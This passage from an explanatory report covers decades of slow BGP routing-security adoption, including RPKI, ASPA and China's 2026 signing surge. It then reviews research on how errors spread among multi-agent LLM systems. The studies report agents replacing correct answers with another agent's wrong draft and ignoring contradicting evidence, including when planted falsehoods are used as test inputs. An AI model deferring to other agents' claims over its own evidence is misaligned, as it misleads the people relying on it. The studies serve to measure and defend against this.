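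APNIC advises providers to reject letters of authorisation, which are easy to forge, and to call the contact listed in the registry instead. The attacker supplied both the letter and the lookalike domain, so a match between them was not evidence that the request was genuine. Calling the number in the registry would have reached the real company, which had never asked for the connection.

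## Why has routing security taken decades to deploy?

Most of the defences that could have stopped the Softaculous attack were old ideas by 2026. Stephen Kent and colleagues at BBN, an American research company, published a full design for signed routes, Secure BGP, in 2000. Testart and Clark count more than 20 proposals from universities, companies and the IETF for securing BGP. Networks eventually used one of these, RPKI, but it developed slowly. CNNIC's *RPKI Deployment Guide* (2025), a handbook from China's national address registry, dates the IETF's working group to 2006–07 and the regional registries' first deployments to about 2011. The main standards appeared in 2012, and a protocol for sending validated RPKI data to routers followed in 2013.

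Networks therefore went more than a decade without an agreed system to install, and once they had one, after 2013, most of them did not install it for years.

### Adoption up to late 2026

Signing a ROA, filtering invalid routes and publishing a provider list are separate decisions, so each needs its own adoption figure. *ru-RPKI-ready* (Gouda, Fontugne and Testart, 2025) found that the share of routed address space with a ROA had grown to between 2.5 and 3 times its 2019 level. The share was about half by then, so it was probably a fifth or less in 2019.

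For later years, IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* (2026) gives counts from 28 September of each year. A /16 has the same weight as a /24 when counting prefixes, but 256 times as much when counting addresses. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) covers filtering. Zhang's *Seventy AS 0 ASPA objects, and the networks behind them* (2026) counts the networks that had an ASPA provider list on 16 November 2026.

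| What the figure measures | Earlier | Latest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of routed prefixes that are valid | About 47% (September 2023), 54.0% (September 2025) | 70.3% (September 2026) | IPinfo |
| Share of IPv4 addresses in valid routes | 42.7% (2023), 47.9% (2024), 53.1% (2025) | 65.0% (September 2026) | IPinfo |
| IPv4 addresses with a ROA, routed or not | 1.66 billion (end of 2024) | 1.82 billion (end of 2025) | APNIC |
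| Share of address-holding organisations with at least one ROA | | 49.3% (early 2025) | Gouda and colleagues |
| Share of vantage points with filtering | | 26.6% (February 2026) | APNIC |
| Networks with an ASPA provider list | 87 (end of 2024), 556 (end of 2025) | 4,136 (November 2026) | APNIC, Zhang |
| Exchanges known to use RFC 9234 | Calgary (2022–23) | Calgary and France-IX (2024) | Laager |

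Figures from different sources are hard to compare. APNIC's *IPv4 Routing Table Report* (2026), which examines one routing table in Japan, found valid ROAs for 614,359 of 1,033,567 entries (59.4%) on 14 February 2026. IPinfo's figure from five months earlier, 54.0%, may be lower partly because it includes prefixes that very few networks can see. Coverage is higher when weighted by traffic, with more than 70% of traffic going to addresses with a ROA, according to *Information Asymmetry and Deployment Gaps in RPKI-based Route Origin Validation* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

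Invalid routes spread less than the filtering figure would suggest, because a few large carriers can block a false route on behalf of thousands of networks that check nothing. According to IPinfo, a typical valid prefix reaches 596 vantage points, compared with two for a typical invalid one. Some of those invalid routes might never have travelled far even without filtering, since nearly half of them reach only one vantage point. But Tian and colleagues tracked the same routes over time and showed that filtering has a large effect of its own.

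ASPA has grown fastest, from about 0.5% of networks at the start of 2026, but the count overstates the protection. Seventy of the networks in Zhang's count declare that they have no provider, and 53 of those appear in no route. More seriously, nine of the 15 providers that customers name most often have published no list of their own. They include Lumen and Hurricane Electric, a large American carrier that 621 networks name as a provider. Customers of these nine remain exposed to forged paths that run through a genuine provider, as the university was in the earlier example.

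Adoption of RFC 9234 is the hardest to measure because a network can adopt it without registering anything. Cloudflare's *BGP Role model* began tracking adoption in August 2026, four years after the RFC became a standard.

### Why networks waited

Engineers could not agree on what to fix. Testart and Clark describe long disputes over which of BGP's weaknesses mattered most and which proposals operators could realistically run. Designs differed in whether they checked only a route's origin or its whole path, and in whether they relied on the registries or the networks themselves as the authority. Agreement required people to give up part of their own design, and they had no incentive to do so.

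Poor data made these disputes harder to settle. One public monitoring tool flagged about 1,300 possible hijacks between May and November 2020, many of them known false alarms. Testart and Clark, working with the research centre CAIDA, searched five years of routing data for networks that hijacked repeatedly. They found about 400 highly likely offenders and another 400 probable ones. Until then, there was little evidence to persuade an operator who doubted that hijacking justified the expense of routing security.

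Carriers also pay for the new equipment, staff and support calls, while most of the benefit goes to the websites and users at either end of a connection. If NexonHost's provider had filtered its customer's routes properly, it would have saved Softaculous from an attack but gained nothing itself. A carrier that acts first is even worse off, because its costs rise while its competitors' don't, and its customers may see no improvement until other carriers follow.

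Operators also fear dropping good routes. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* recounts how a misconfigured ROA once cut off all of North Korea's small internet. According to APNIC, filtering lags behind signing partly because of worries about lost traffic, incomplete checks on customers' networks and old provisioning systems. Signing carries less risk, and the tools for it are more mature.

The danger is real, but counting invalid prefixes can overstate it. In Spain, 28.2% of routed IPv4 prefixes are invalid, the highest share of any country IPinfo compared, but the figure falls to 0.057% when prefixes are weighted by the number of addresses they contain and how many vantage points see them. WIND TRE, an Italian operator, announces 34 routes that are invalid under its own ROAs. Those routes reach at most 77 vantage points, while the larger signed blocks around them reach about 617, so most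 traffic can still reach its destination.

Testart and Clark add that no check perfectly separates attacks from legitimate routes. Critics call a check pointless if it lets some attacks through and harmful if it blocks some legitimate routes. Origin validation has faced both complaints, because anyone can forge an origin and an outdated ROA can disconnect its owner.

National law can only partly solve the problem. A government can require its own carriers to filter, but a false route may come from a network abroad and pass through carriers in several other countries. In 2008, no American regulator could have protected YouTube by making PCCW, a Hong Kong company, check Pakistan Telecom's announcement.

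### A model with two groups

Signing a ROA has no effect unless other networks filter routes against it, and they can only check routes that a signed ROA covers. The following model illustrates this problem with invented numbers, so only the pattern matters.

Suppose all networks are alike, and each decides separately whether to sign and whether to filter. Let *s* be the share that sign and *f* the share that filter. Both activities cost 2. The benefit of signing grows with filtering, and the benefit of filtering grows with signing:

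- signing pays 10*f* − 2;
- filtering pays 5*s* − 2.

Networks adopt a measure when its net benefit is positive and drop it when its net benefit is negative. Signing is worthwhile once more than 20% of networks filter, since it breaks even at 10 × 0.2 = 2, and filtering is worthwhile once more than 40% sign, since it breaks even at 5 × 0.4 = 2.

| Share that sign | Share that filter | Signing pays | Filtering pays | Result |
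|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | −2 | −2 | Nobody starts |
| 30% | 10% | −1 | −0.5 | Both shares fall |
| 40% | 20% | 0 | 0 | A push up or down decides the outcome |
| 50% | 30% | 1 | 0.5 | Both shares rise |
| 100% | 100% | 8 | 3 | Nobody stops |

No adoption and full adoption are both stable. If no network signs or filters, a network that starts signing alone loses 2. If every network does both, a network that stops signing loses 8. Every network is better off under full adoption, but none can bring it about alone. If 50% sign and only 10% filter, the two shares move in opposite directions, and the outcome depends on which moves faster.

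A subsidy has to be large enough to make signing worthwhile before any network filters. Paying each signer 1 lowers the threshold for signing from 20% filtering to 10%, but a network that signs when nobody filters still loses 1. Paying each signer 3 makes signing worthwhile even then. Once everyone signs, a network gains 3 by filtering, so networks start to filter. When more than 20% of them do, the payments can stop and networks will continue to sign.

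A customer requirement can do the same without reaching everyone. Suppose cloud companies refuse unsigned addresses, and 45% of networks need those companies' services. Those networks sign regardless of the other benefits. Filtering then has a net benefit of 0.25, so it spreads, and once more than 20% of networks filter, the remaining networks sign too. If the requirement reached only 30% of networks, the net benefit of filtering would be −0.5, and signing would stop at 30%.

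The model leaves out network size, which matters in practice because a filter at a global carrier blocks far more false routes than a filter at a retailer. Persuading a dozen large carriers to filter routes might therefore be enough, even though the model appears to require filtering by a fifth of all networks.

The other is free-riding, since a network gains little by checking for false routes that its neighbours already drop. If the net benefit of filtering is 5*s*(1 − *f*) − 2, it shrinks as others filter and, when everyone signs, reaches zero at *f* = 0.6. Adoption then settles with every network signing and 60% filtering, and no network has a reason to change. This version fits the record better. Indonesia had ROAs for 90.6% of its IPv4 routes by late 2025, according to APNIC, but its filtering rate was little over 22%.

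### Research on partial deployment

In *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter assumed that a protocol's value to each user depends on how many others have adopted it, and concluded that a useful protocol may never catch on. They compared several remedies, including subsidies, mandates, bundling the protocol with something people already want, and helping small groups adopt it together. Group adoption works for a tool such as encrypted remote login, which one organisation can install on its own machines and servers. It works badly for routing, because a network can't control the distant carriers that choose between its route and a false one.

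In *Let the Market Drive Deployment*, Phillipa Gill, Michael Schapira and Sharon Goldberg (2011) examined whether revenue, rather than security, could motivate networks to adopt protocols that sign the whole path, such as BGPsec. They assumed that networks with the new protocol would use security only to break ties between otherwise equal routes. A carrier would adopt the protocol if it expected those ties to bring it enough extra paying traffic, and would install a simpler version for its small customers. In simulations on a map of the internet, a few well-chosen early adopters could lead most other networks to adopt the protocol. Under some conditions, however, a carrier could earn more by switching it off again.

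In *BGP Security in Partial Deployment* (2013), Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira examined how much protection path signing would provide while only some networks used it. They surveyed 100 network operators about how they would rank a secure route against a cheap or short one, then simulated attacks under those policies. Few operators would put security first. Under the more popular policies, path signing added little protection beyond origin validation, because an attacker could offer an unsigned route that looked cheaper or shorter, and a network with a genuine signed route would switch to it.

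The last two results are compatible because one concerns revenue and the other security. Gill and colleagues showed that carriers might adopt path signing to attract traffic, even if it protected them little at first. Nobody has tested this in practice, since the early adopters never came forward and BGPsec remains almost unused. The findings of Lychev and colleagues help explain why, since a network that signed paths would have spent a lot for little more security than RPKI provided.

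Origin validation suffers less from this problem because it doesn't need an unbroken chain of participants. A carrier that drops invalid routes protects the traffic it carries from the first day, even if no other network on the path has upgraded. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, even partial filtering prevented many hijacks.

### What moved adoption

Registries made signing easy by offering to do it for their members. *Routing Security Update* (Gorman, 2026) reports that 98% of the 8,403 organisations that had signed up for RPKI at ARIN, the registry for the United States, Canada and parts of the Caribbean, used this hosted service. New registrations rose every year, from 727 in 2021 to 1,839 in 2025. A small network can now sign a ROA through a web page without expertise in cryptography.

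The signatures then began to have an effect because large carriers started dropping invalid routes. Gouda and colleagues report that most of the biggest transit providers now do so. Since smaller networks depend on those providers, decisions by a few of them can change how much filtering a whole country has. This also makes filtering very uneven across regions. In February 2026, APNIC measured filtering rates of 61.3% in ARIN's region, 35.3% in RIPE NCC's and 13.2% in its own.

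Internet exchanges have a similar influence, because one change to a route server affects every member that uses it. The exchanges in Calgary and France extended RFC 9234's protection to their members through their route servers. An exchange can also make filtering easier. APNIC (2026) agreed in May to train members of NNIX, a Chinese exchange, and to place a copy of the RPKI data there so that nearby networks can fetch it faster.

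Commercial requirements have pushed networks to adopt routing security where the security benefit alone did not. Gouda and colleagues note that some cloud companies require customers to sign ROAs before using certain services. Gorman names such requirements as one reason for ARIN's growth, alongside training and encouragement from other operators. Nobody has measured how much each contributed, but requirements have a clear advantage because a network that would never see the benefit of preventing a hijack notices immediately if a supplier refuses its addresses.

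Governments have mostly relied on persuasion and coordination. In 2024 the US telecoms regulator, the FCC, proposed that internet providers draw up plans for adopting RPKI. American public bodies have been slow to adopt it themselves. Only 6.9% of the address space that ARIN attributes to government organisations has a ROA, compared with 48.1% for companies and individuals. But the share of government organisations registered for RPKI rose from 7.6% to 20.0% in a year, so more ROAs may follow.

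Indonesia moved faster, raising its coverage from 66% to 90% in 2025, mostly between July and December. APNIC's *Three of the best* (2025) credits coordinated technical action for the increase.

### China's jump from 4% to 81%

China had been the largest gap in the system. Using figures from APNIC's research arm, Kentik reports that China's ROA coverage rose from 4% to 81% between April and July 2026. Two other datasets support these dates. IPinfo found that only 2.9% of China's routed prefixes were valid at the end of December 2025, and the other dataset shows that 83.0% of China's IPv4 addresses were in valid routes by 28 September 2026.

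The registry's records narrow the period further. CNNIC's ROAs produced 2,336 entries on validators' lists on 1 April and 95,535 on 20 July. A single ROA for China Mobile's backbone grew from 69 entries to 19,975, and regional networks of China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom also had large increases. Kentik also found that by some time in May, most of the traffic it could see going to China was probably heading for valid routes.

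Kentik doesn't explain why this happened. The hijacks of Chinese carriers came too late to have started the change. BGPKIT dates the first one to 10 June, more than two months after the first of those snapshots and after the crossover in traffic. The NNIX agreement also came too late.

The preparations began in 2025. CNNIC published a deployment guide that October, co-written with the three big carriers or their research institutes. It advised address holders to sign for their most important services first and recommended hosted signing for beginners. CNNIC (2026) lists a forum on routing security on 18 October, a test across several networks, and a training event in December with more than 240 participants. By March 2026, APNIC expected China's figures to improve because of CNNIC's commitments.

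The guide also gives reasons, linking routing security to national sovereignty and the protection of critical infrastructure. It describes RPKI as a kind of passport for international connections and warns that networks without it could become harder to reach or be marginalized. A coordinated decision by the registry and the state-owned carriers is therefore the most likely cause. No government order is on public record, so the ministries' role remains unclear.

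An earlier voluntary pledge had much less effect. China Telecom joined MANRS, an industry programme for good routing practice, in late 2020. Kentik knows of no major leak involving a Chinese carrier since then, so China Telecom may well have improved its filters. But more than five years later, China's ROA coverage was still about 4%.

The number of signed addresses worldwide rose by a record amount in the year to September 2026, mostly because of a decision by China, which accounted for almost 60% of the increase. There was no general acceleration. Outside China, coverage rose from 58.0% to 63.2%, a slightly smaller rise than the year before, although Egypt went from 23% to 99% and Mexico from 37% to 78%.

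These figures cover only signing, so they do not show whether Chinese carriers have begun to drop invalid routes from other networks. The attackers switched from forging origins to forging paths on 19 July, when most of China's addresses had ROAs. The signatures may have forced the change, but the attackers' reasons are unknown.

### What incentives do not explain

China's case suggests that incentives don't explain the whole delay. Foreign carriers had been dropping invalid routes for years, so Chinese networks could have benefited from signing long before 2026. The benefits of signing changed less than the coordination between the organisations involved. Once the registry and three carriers had a common plan, they signed most of the country's address space in under four months.

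Gouda and colleagues looked for similar obstacles elsewhere and divided adoption into five stages: learning about RPKI, being persuaded, planning, implementing the plan and maintaining it. They combined routing data with registry records to see what was keeping each unsigned prefix from being signed, and asked operators and registries about their experience. They counted a prefix as ready if its holder had a certificate for it, no smaller block inside it was in use, and the holder had not passed it on to a customer. Signing such a prefix is unlikely to make anyone else's route invalid.

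One study found that 47% of the unsigned IPv4 prefixes and 71% of the unsigned IPv6 prefixes would take little technical effort to sign. Just ten organisations could raise global coverage by 7% for IPv4 and 19% for IPv6. The study identified planning as the main obstacle. A large provider has to find out which customers use parts of its blocks and which networks announce them, then sign in an order that doesn't disconnect anyone. No standard procedure for this existed, so the researchers wrote one and built a tool to support it.

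By their figures, 49.3% of direct address holders had signed at least one ROA in early 2025 and 44.9% had signed for all their space, so about nine in ten of those that had started had finished. Those that hadn't finished may include some very large holders, but for most organisations the hard part seems to come before the first ROA. At ARIN, about 15% of the organisations that registered for RPKI have never created one.

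Some holders probably leave easy work undone because they gain too little from doing it. Weak incentives don't explain the delay at an organisation that has signed up and wants to proceed but doesn't know which of its customers it might cut off. Better records would help that organisation, while a larger reward might only lead it to sign carelessly.

Legal obstacles are easier to measure. ARIN provides RPKI only for addresses covered by an agreement with it, and some early holders received their blocks before such agreements existed. Gouda and colleagues say that changes to the rules for these older blocks helped adoption. By April 2026, according to Gorman, agreements covered 1,547 million of the 1,651 million IPv4 addresses ARIN had allocated, and 790 million had ROAs. Of the 861 million without ROAs, only 104 million, or about 12%, were ineligible because no agreement covered them. The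 lack of an agreement may once have been a major barrier, but it now explains only a small part of the missing ROA coverage.

Sometimes networks can't adopt a security measure because their registry doesn't yet offer the service. Networks that rely on hosted signing, whatever their incentives, can't publish an ASPA provider list until their registry is ready to sign it. RIPE NCC's members could easily publish these lists only from 2025, and ARIN's only from January 2026. APNIC planned to offer them by mid-2026, and ARIN's *NRO RPKI Program* (2025) records that all five registries committed to doing so by the end of 2026. The number of networks with a list rose more than sevenfold between the end of 2025 and November 2026, while those services were opening.

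## How do honest errors spread through groups of AI agents?

Routers pass on a false route without judging whether it is true. AI agents interpret what they receive, so they may correct a false statement, ignore it or repeat it in new words. Researchers have only recently begun to measure how often each happens, mostly in small groups of agents they set up themselves.

### How a false statement becomes a premise

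Suppose the hotel's agent in the Lisbon example misreads the deadline for free cancellation. The booking system shows "04/03", meaning 4 March, and the agent reads it as 3 April.

1. The hotel's agent tells the agency's agent that the guest can cancel free of charge until 3 April.
2. The agency's agent tells the traveller's assistant that the booking is "flexible until April", without saying where this came from.
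3. The assistant saves a note of it. Later it asks an insurance company's agent whether the traveller needs cancellation cover, and mentions the flexible booking.
4. The insurer's agent replies that she doesn't, because she can cancel the hotel until April.
5. In late March the traveller asks whether she can still cancel. The assistant finds three statements that agree: the agency's message, its own note and the insurer's reply.

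All three rest on one misreading, and no agent has lied or broken a rule. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, describe the general pattern, in which agents treat other agents' outputs as premises and their own stored errors later look like confirmation. Let's Encrypt's test locations similarly agreed about Softaculous because they all depended on the same false route.

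Agents often fail to correct an error even when evidence contradicts it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems in which nobody had planted a mistake. An AI model, Claude, read the full record of each run and traced the failure to its earliest cause. The typical error entered about a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error.

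These figures come only from failed runs, so the study cannot show how often groups of agents catch their mistakes in time to complete the task.

### When does an agent adopt another agent's mistake?

*Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes three possible outcomes of a handoff between agents: the receiving agent may pass on an error, correct it, or replace a correct answer with a wrong one. A count of wrong final answers does not show which of these occurred.

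*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents give up correct answers they would have reached alone. One agent drafted an answer, and a second agent received the draft along with the documents or database description needed to check it. The mistakes in the drafts were the first agent's own. The researchers compared each receiver's answers with and without the draft, using five sets of questions and five receiving models.

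The receivers answered 2,667 of the items correctly when working alone. When they saw the draft, they got 297 of those (11%) wrong, and the rate reached 32% for one combination of model and question set. Many of the drafts were correct, so the error rate after a wrong draft must have been higher than the overall 11%. In 77 of the 82 switches from right to wrong that the researchers examined, the receiver had adopted the draft's specific wrong answer.

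Several obvious precautions did little. Presenting the draft as unverified tool output, removing the sender's label, or telling the receiver to put the evidence first made no clear difference. Having the receiver answer before it saw the draft didn't help either. Step-by-step reasoning helped some models and hurt others. In the reasoning the researchers examined, receivers cited the right evidence and then gave the wrong answer from the draft.

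Drafts also helped receivers with questions they would have got wrong, so ignoring other agents is not a solution. For receivers with their own evidence, the help and the harm almost cancelled out. Removing a correct draft cut accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, so a filter that deletes suspect messages has to be right most of the time to be worth using. On database questions, where 61% of the drafts were wrong, at least 66% of the messages it deleted would have to be wrong. On a set where only 13% of the drafts were wrong, that threshold rose to 94%. The filter is therefore hardest to justify when the sender is usually reliable.

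Telling the receiver exactly where the error was helped most. A general warning helped less, and pointing to the wrong place did not help.

### A model of how errors spread

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model one false statement moving through a group in rounds. Their model uses four quantities:

- The **adoption probability**, sᵢ(t), is the chance that agent i states the falsehood or relies on it in round t.
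- The **spread rate**, β, is the chance that an agent holding the falsehood passes it to a given reader in one round.
- The **recovery rate**, δ, is the chance that an agent drops the falsehood in one round, whether by forgetting it, correcting itself or checking an outside source.
- The **network matrix**, A, records who reads whom. The entry in row i and column j is 1 if agent i reads agent j's output, and 0 if it doesn't.

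An agent holds the falsehood in the next round if it held it already and did not recover, or if it did not hold it and at least one other agent passed it on:

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β sⱼ(t))]

The product, taken over every agent j whose output agent i reads, is the chance that none of them passes the falsehood on. One minus the product is the chance that at least one does. If agent i reads two agents that certainly hold the falsehood and β is 0.3, the chance that agent i adopts it is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%.

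The equation becomes simpler at the start, when every adoption probability is small. The factor 1 − sᵢ(t) is then close to 1, and the chance that at least one agent passes the falsehood on is close to the sum of the separate chances:

sᵢ(t+1) ≈ (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + β Σⱼ sⱼ(t)

For the whole group, each round multiplies the list of adoption probabilities by (1 − δ)I + βA, where I is the matrix that leaves a list unchanged. The long-run outcome depends on the spectral radius of A, written ρ(A), which is the largest absolute value among A's eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a pattern without changing its shape. The dominant pattern is multiplied by 1 − δ + βρ(A) each round. That factor is greater than 1, and the falsehood spreads, when βρ(A) is greater than δ.

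Suppose a hub exchanges messages with five other agents, which do not talk to each other, and the hub's adoption probability is √5, or about 2.24, times that of each outer agent. We can represent these relative probabilities with a weight of √5 for the hub and 1 for each outer agent. The hub reads five agents whose weights add up to 5, which is √5 times its own weight. Each outer agent reads only the hub, whose weight is √5 times the outer agent's own. Multiplying by the matrix A therefore scales every weight by √5, so ρ(A) is about 2.24.

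With a spread rate of 0.1 and a recovery rate of 0.2, the condition gives these results:

| Arrangement | ρ(A) | βρ(A) | Growth factor per round | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub and three others | 1.73 | 0.17 | 0.97 | The error fades |
| Hub and four others | 2 | 0.2 | 1 | It stays level |
| Hub and five others | 2.24 | 0.22 | 1.02 | It spreads |
| Six agents that all read each other | 5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | It spreads quickly |
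| One-way chain of six agents | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | It fades |

The agents are equally careful in every row, so the outcomes differ only because of the connections between them. But the condition doesn't include the length of the task. At 2.4% growth per round, an error around the five-agent hub would take about 30 rounds to double.

### Why an error can cross a chain that the condition calls safe

In a one-way chain, each agent reads only what the agent before it writes. Nothing an agent writes comes back to it, so no pattern can sustain itself and ρ(A) is zero. ρ(A) is also zero for any other arrangement without a loop. The condition therefore predicts that an error in a chain will fade, as long as agents recover at all.

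But an error only has to cross each link once to reach the end of a chain. If each agent has a 90% chance of passing it on, the error has a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of crossing all four links of a five-agent chain on the first attempt.

Xie and colleagues' data include this case. They gave one agent in a five-agent chain a random codeword and counted how many agents repeated it within five rounds. The best-fitting spread rate β was 0.92 and the best-fitting recovery rate δ was 0.005. Because the chain passes information only forwards, ρ(A) is zero, so βρ(A) is less than δ and the codeword should have faded. Instead, it reached 92% of the agents on average. Two of the six agent frameworks they tested, LangChain and MetaGPT, also pass information only forwards. A planted error reached 89% of the agents in LangChain and 100% in MetaGPT.

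The researchers do not discuss the conflict, but they call their risk indicator a "theoretical heuristic", not a calibrated predictor of risk. The full equation fits the chain well, so the problem is the shortcut. With a recovery rate of 0.005, an agent holds an error for about 200 rounds on average, and the chain produces its final answer long before that.

The condition can also raise a false alarm. With the researchers' defence switched on, the fitted spread rate in one hub arrangement fell from 0.42 to 0.07, and the error reached only 18% of the agents by the end, compared with 80% without the defence. The condition still predicts spread, because 0.07 × 1.73 is greater than the recovery rate, which was zero. When recovery is zero, the condition counts any spread as growth, however slow.

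The fitted recovery rates are weak evidence about honest mistakes, because agents have nothing to correct in a meaningless codeword. The researchers also fitted the model to records of planted attacks and again found recovery rates close to zero, although the fit was looser.

### Where the error starts

Xie and colleagues' main experiment used six common frameworks for building groups of agents, with three or four agents in each group. They planted an outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's instructions. The notice eventually reached every agent in five of the frameworks, even in groups with a reviewer. It spread one agent at a time in chains, and to all the other agents at once in hub arrangements after the hub adopted it. In groups with a shared conversation, it spread within three steps.

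In the two hub frameworks, the starting point made a large difference:

| Framework | Error planted in the hub | Error planted in an outer agent |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% |
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% |

Here the hub is six to ten times as influential as a worker, but for a hub with three workers, the model's early-growth calculation gives an error in the hub only about 1.7 times the weight of one in a worker. A likely reason for the difference is that the model uses the same spread rate for every link, although a manager's instruction probably carries more weight than a worker's report.

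The near-total spread also depends on how the error entered. The researchers had put the notice in the models' instructions, which models are trained to follow. When they inserted a bare false claim as an ordinary message, it rarely reached the final result, although it did in 46.7% of MetaGPT's runs on a set of maths problems. An agent's honest error is probably more like the bare claim, unless it ends up in a plan or specification that later agents treat as settled.

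A mistake in a shared source does more damage than one that reaches a single agent. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted factual errors in questions given to groups of agents arranged in six different ways. Average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when the error was in task text that several agents read, compared with about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it. Agents that share a corrupted question have no clean copy to compare it with, which could have helped them notice that something was wrong.

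### Predicting spread from single agents

Yu and colleagues also tried to predict how an error would affect a whole group from the behaviour of its members. They ran the same question with and without a planted error and scored how much each agent's input and output changed. The scores covered four kinds of error, including factual errors and made-up claims. They used many such pairs of runs to estimate how strongly each agent responds to a change in its input, and how that input changes when earlier agents' outputs change.

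The predicted effect on the group is the product of these responses along each path, summed over all paths. Suppose there is only one kind of error, and the hotel's agent passes on 0.8 of any change, the agency's agent 0.5 and the assistant all of it. The effect on the final answer along this path is 0.8 × 0.5 × 1, or 0.4. If a second path through the insurer's agent adds 0.2, the total is 0.6. Every task has a finite number of steps, so the sum always ends. The method therefore works for one-way chains, unlike the spectral radius.

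The researchers ranked test conditions by predicted effect and compared that ranking with the measured one. The rank correlation averaged 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. Direct regression, which predicts the final change from the initial one and ignores the steps between, averaged 0.47.

The method is better at ranking effects than at estimating their size. Its average error was about 0.23, compared with 0.25 for direct regression. On questions about photosynthesis, it ranked conditions well (0.82) but misjudged effect sizes by 0.39 on average. Another weakness is that the AI model that scored the changes for these predictions could see information about the planted errors, though it was instructed not to treat this as evidence.

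A ranking is still enough to decide where to intervene. When the researchers gave retrieved evidence to one agent chosen by this method, accuracy was on average 19 percentage points higher than with no retrieval, and the agents processed 16% more text. But the researchers needed to see every agent's input and output, and a travel agency can't see those of a hotel's agent.

### Do longer chains correct errors or amplify them?

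In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) let errors arise naturally in chains of two or three agents, with each later agent revising the answers before it. They ran 500 chains on ten topics, including DNA and the Roman Empire. Each answer received a score from 0 to 1 for unsupported or false content, with higher scores meaning more of it. In three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.42 for the first agent to 0.27 for the last. Two-agent chains improved less, from 0.41 to 0.35.

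The researchers also followed individual claims from one agent to the next:

| What happened to the claim | First to second agent | Second to third agent |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 31.8% | 38.6% |
| Weakened | 18.5% | 20.4% |
| Error preserved | 24.7% | 17.9% |
| Error amplified | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| Deleted | 10.6% | 12.1% |
| True claim distorted or removed | 3.4% | 4.1% |
| Changed in some other way | 2.1% | 1.3% |

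Agents corrected errors more often than they amplified them, but some of the improvement came from agents saying less. Deleting a doubtful claim lowers the error score even if no agent finds out what is true. In three-agent chains, the final answers were also slightly less accurate than the first ones (0.769 compared with 0.789).

Part of the improvement may not come from correction. In the main experiment, the models appear to have always run in the same order (GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3, LLaMA-3-70B), since the averages reported for the first and last models match the averages for those positions. The scores could therefore have fallen because LLaMA-3-70B made fewer unsupported claims, regardless of the text it received. In a separate test of six different orders, chains ending with LLaMA-3-70B scored 0.26 to 0.27, and those ending with GPT-5.3 scored 0.33 to 0.34. The researchers also report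 that rewriting by later models could raise the score after a reliable start. Another agent is therefore a safeguard only if it is better at the task than the earlier agents or can check something they could not.

Correction among agents is hard to measure. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-examined a test in which three agents planned a trip together. An AI judge compared their messages with the facts, and it counted agents that reported a teammate's error as having made the error themselves. For example, a message saying that a teammate named the wrong airport may also contain the name of that airport. A judge that misses the difference will score a group that catches its mistakes as if it had spread them.

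### Stopping an error between agents

Xie and colleagues' defence is a program that sits between the agents and keeps a history of every claim. It handles each message in four steps:

1. It splits the message into single claims.
2. It compares each claim with those it has already confirmed. Claims that follow from confirmed ones go through.
3. If a claim contradicts a confirmed one, the program holds the message and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it.
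4. Claims that are neither confirmed nor contradicted go through with a warning label in the fastest mode. In the strictest mode the program checks all of them against outside evidence, and in the middle mode only those from influential agents such as the hub.

The defence kept the error out of the final result in 89% of runs in its fastest mode, 93% in its middle mode and 94% in its strictest, averaged over three frameworks and three kinds of planted falsehood. Asking each agent to first review its own message kept the error out in 32% of runs. Some individual results were much worse than the averages, and the lowest was 58%, for LangGraph in the fastest mode. The strictest mode succeeded five percentage points more often than the fastest but used almost three times as much text per successful run.

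Blocking false claims was essential. When the program could detect them but not block them, only 3.1% of runs stayed clean, compared with 2.2% with no defence. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that, in ordinary failures, agents and tools sometimes detected a problem but nothing removed it.

The tests used deliberate falsehoods, some persuasively worded, so the figures may not apply to honest mistakes. The program also had access to every message and to a knowledge base that the researchers had built for these tasks. Agents from different companies have no shared record of confirmed facts, and no program that all of them would allow to read and hold their messages.

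### From small test groups to agents with different owners

Experiments with planted errors show how far a mistake can spread, but not how often agents make one. Gong and colleagues used natural errors, but only across a single handoff and on questions with definite answers. They also gave the receiving agents complete and correct evidence, which agents in practice often lack.

The groups were also small, with about two to six agents in most experiments. In a group of four, persuading one hub agent of an error is enough to mislead everyone. A network of thousands might contain more independent checks, or more agents that rely on the same few sources. We can't tell from these studies which effect would be stronger.

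The researchers also controlled every agent in their groups. Separate ownership might help, because agents built on different models are less likely to make the same mistake. But it might also make errors harder to correct, because an agent cannot inspect the tools and records behind another company's answer.

Finally, the numbers are specific to the models tested. Gong and colleagues relied mainly on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and Yu and colleagues tested only three models from the Qwen family. When Gong and colleagues used more accurate models to write the drafts, the drafts contained fewer errors to pass on, but receivers still gave up some correct answers. Better models will probably make such failures rarer but not eliminate them.

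### How this differs from a route leak

Groups of agents have a defence that routing has never had, because an agent can replace a false statement with a true one. A router can drop a leaked route but cannot repair it. In Jamshidi and colleagues' chains, correction was the most common outcome.

A router's local preference setting makes it favour one neighbour's routes over another's, but agents have no setting as dependable. In Gong and colleagues' tests, the receiving agents followed wrong drafts about as often whatever label the drafts had.

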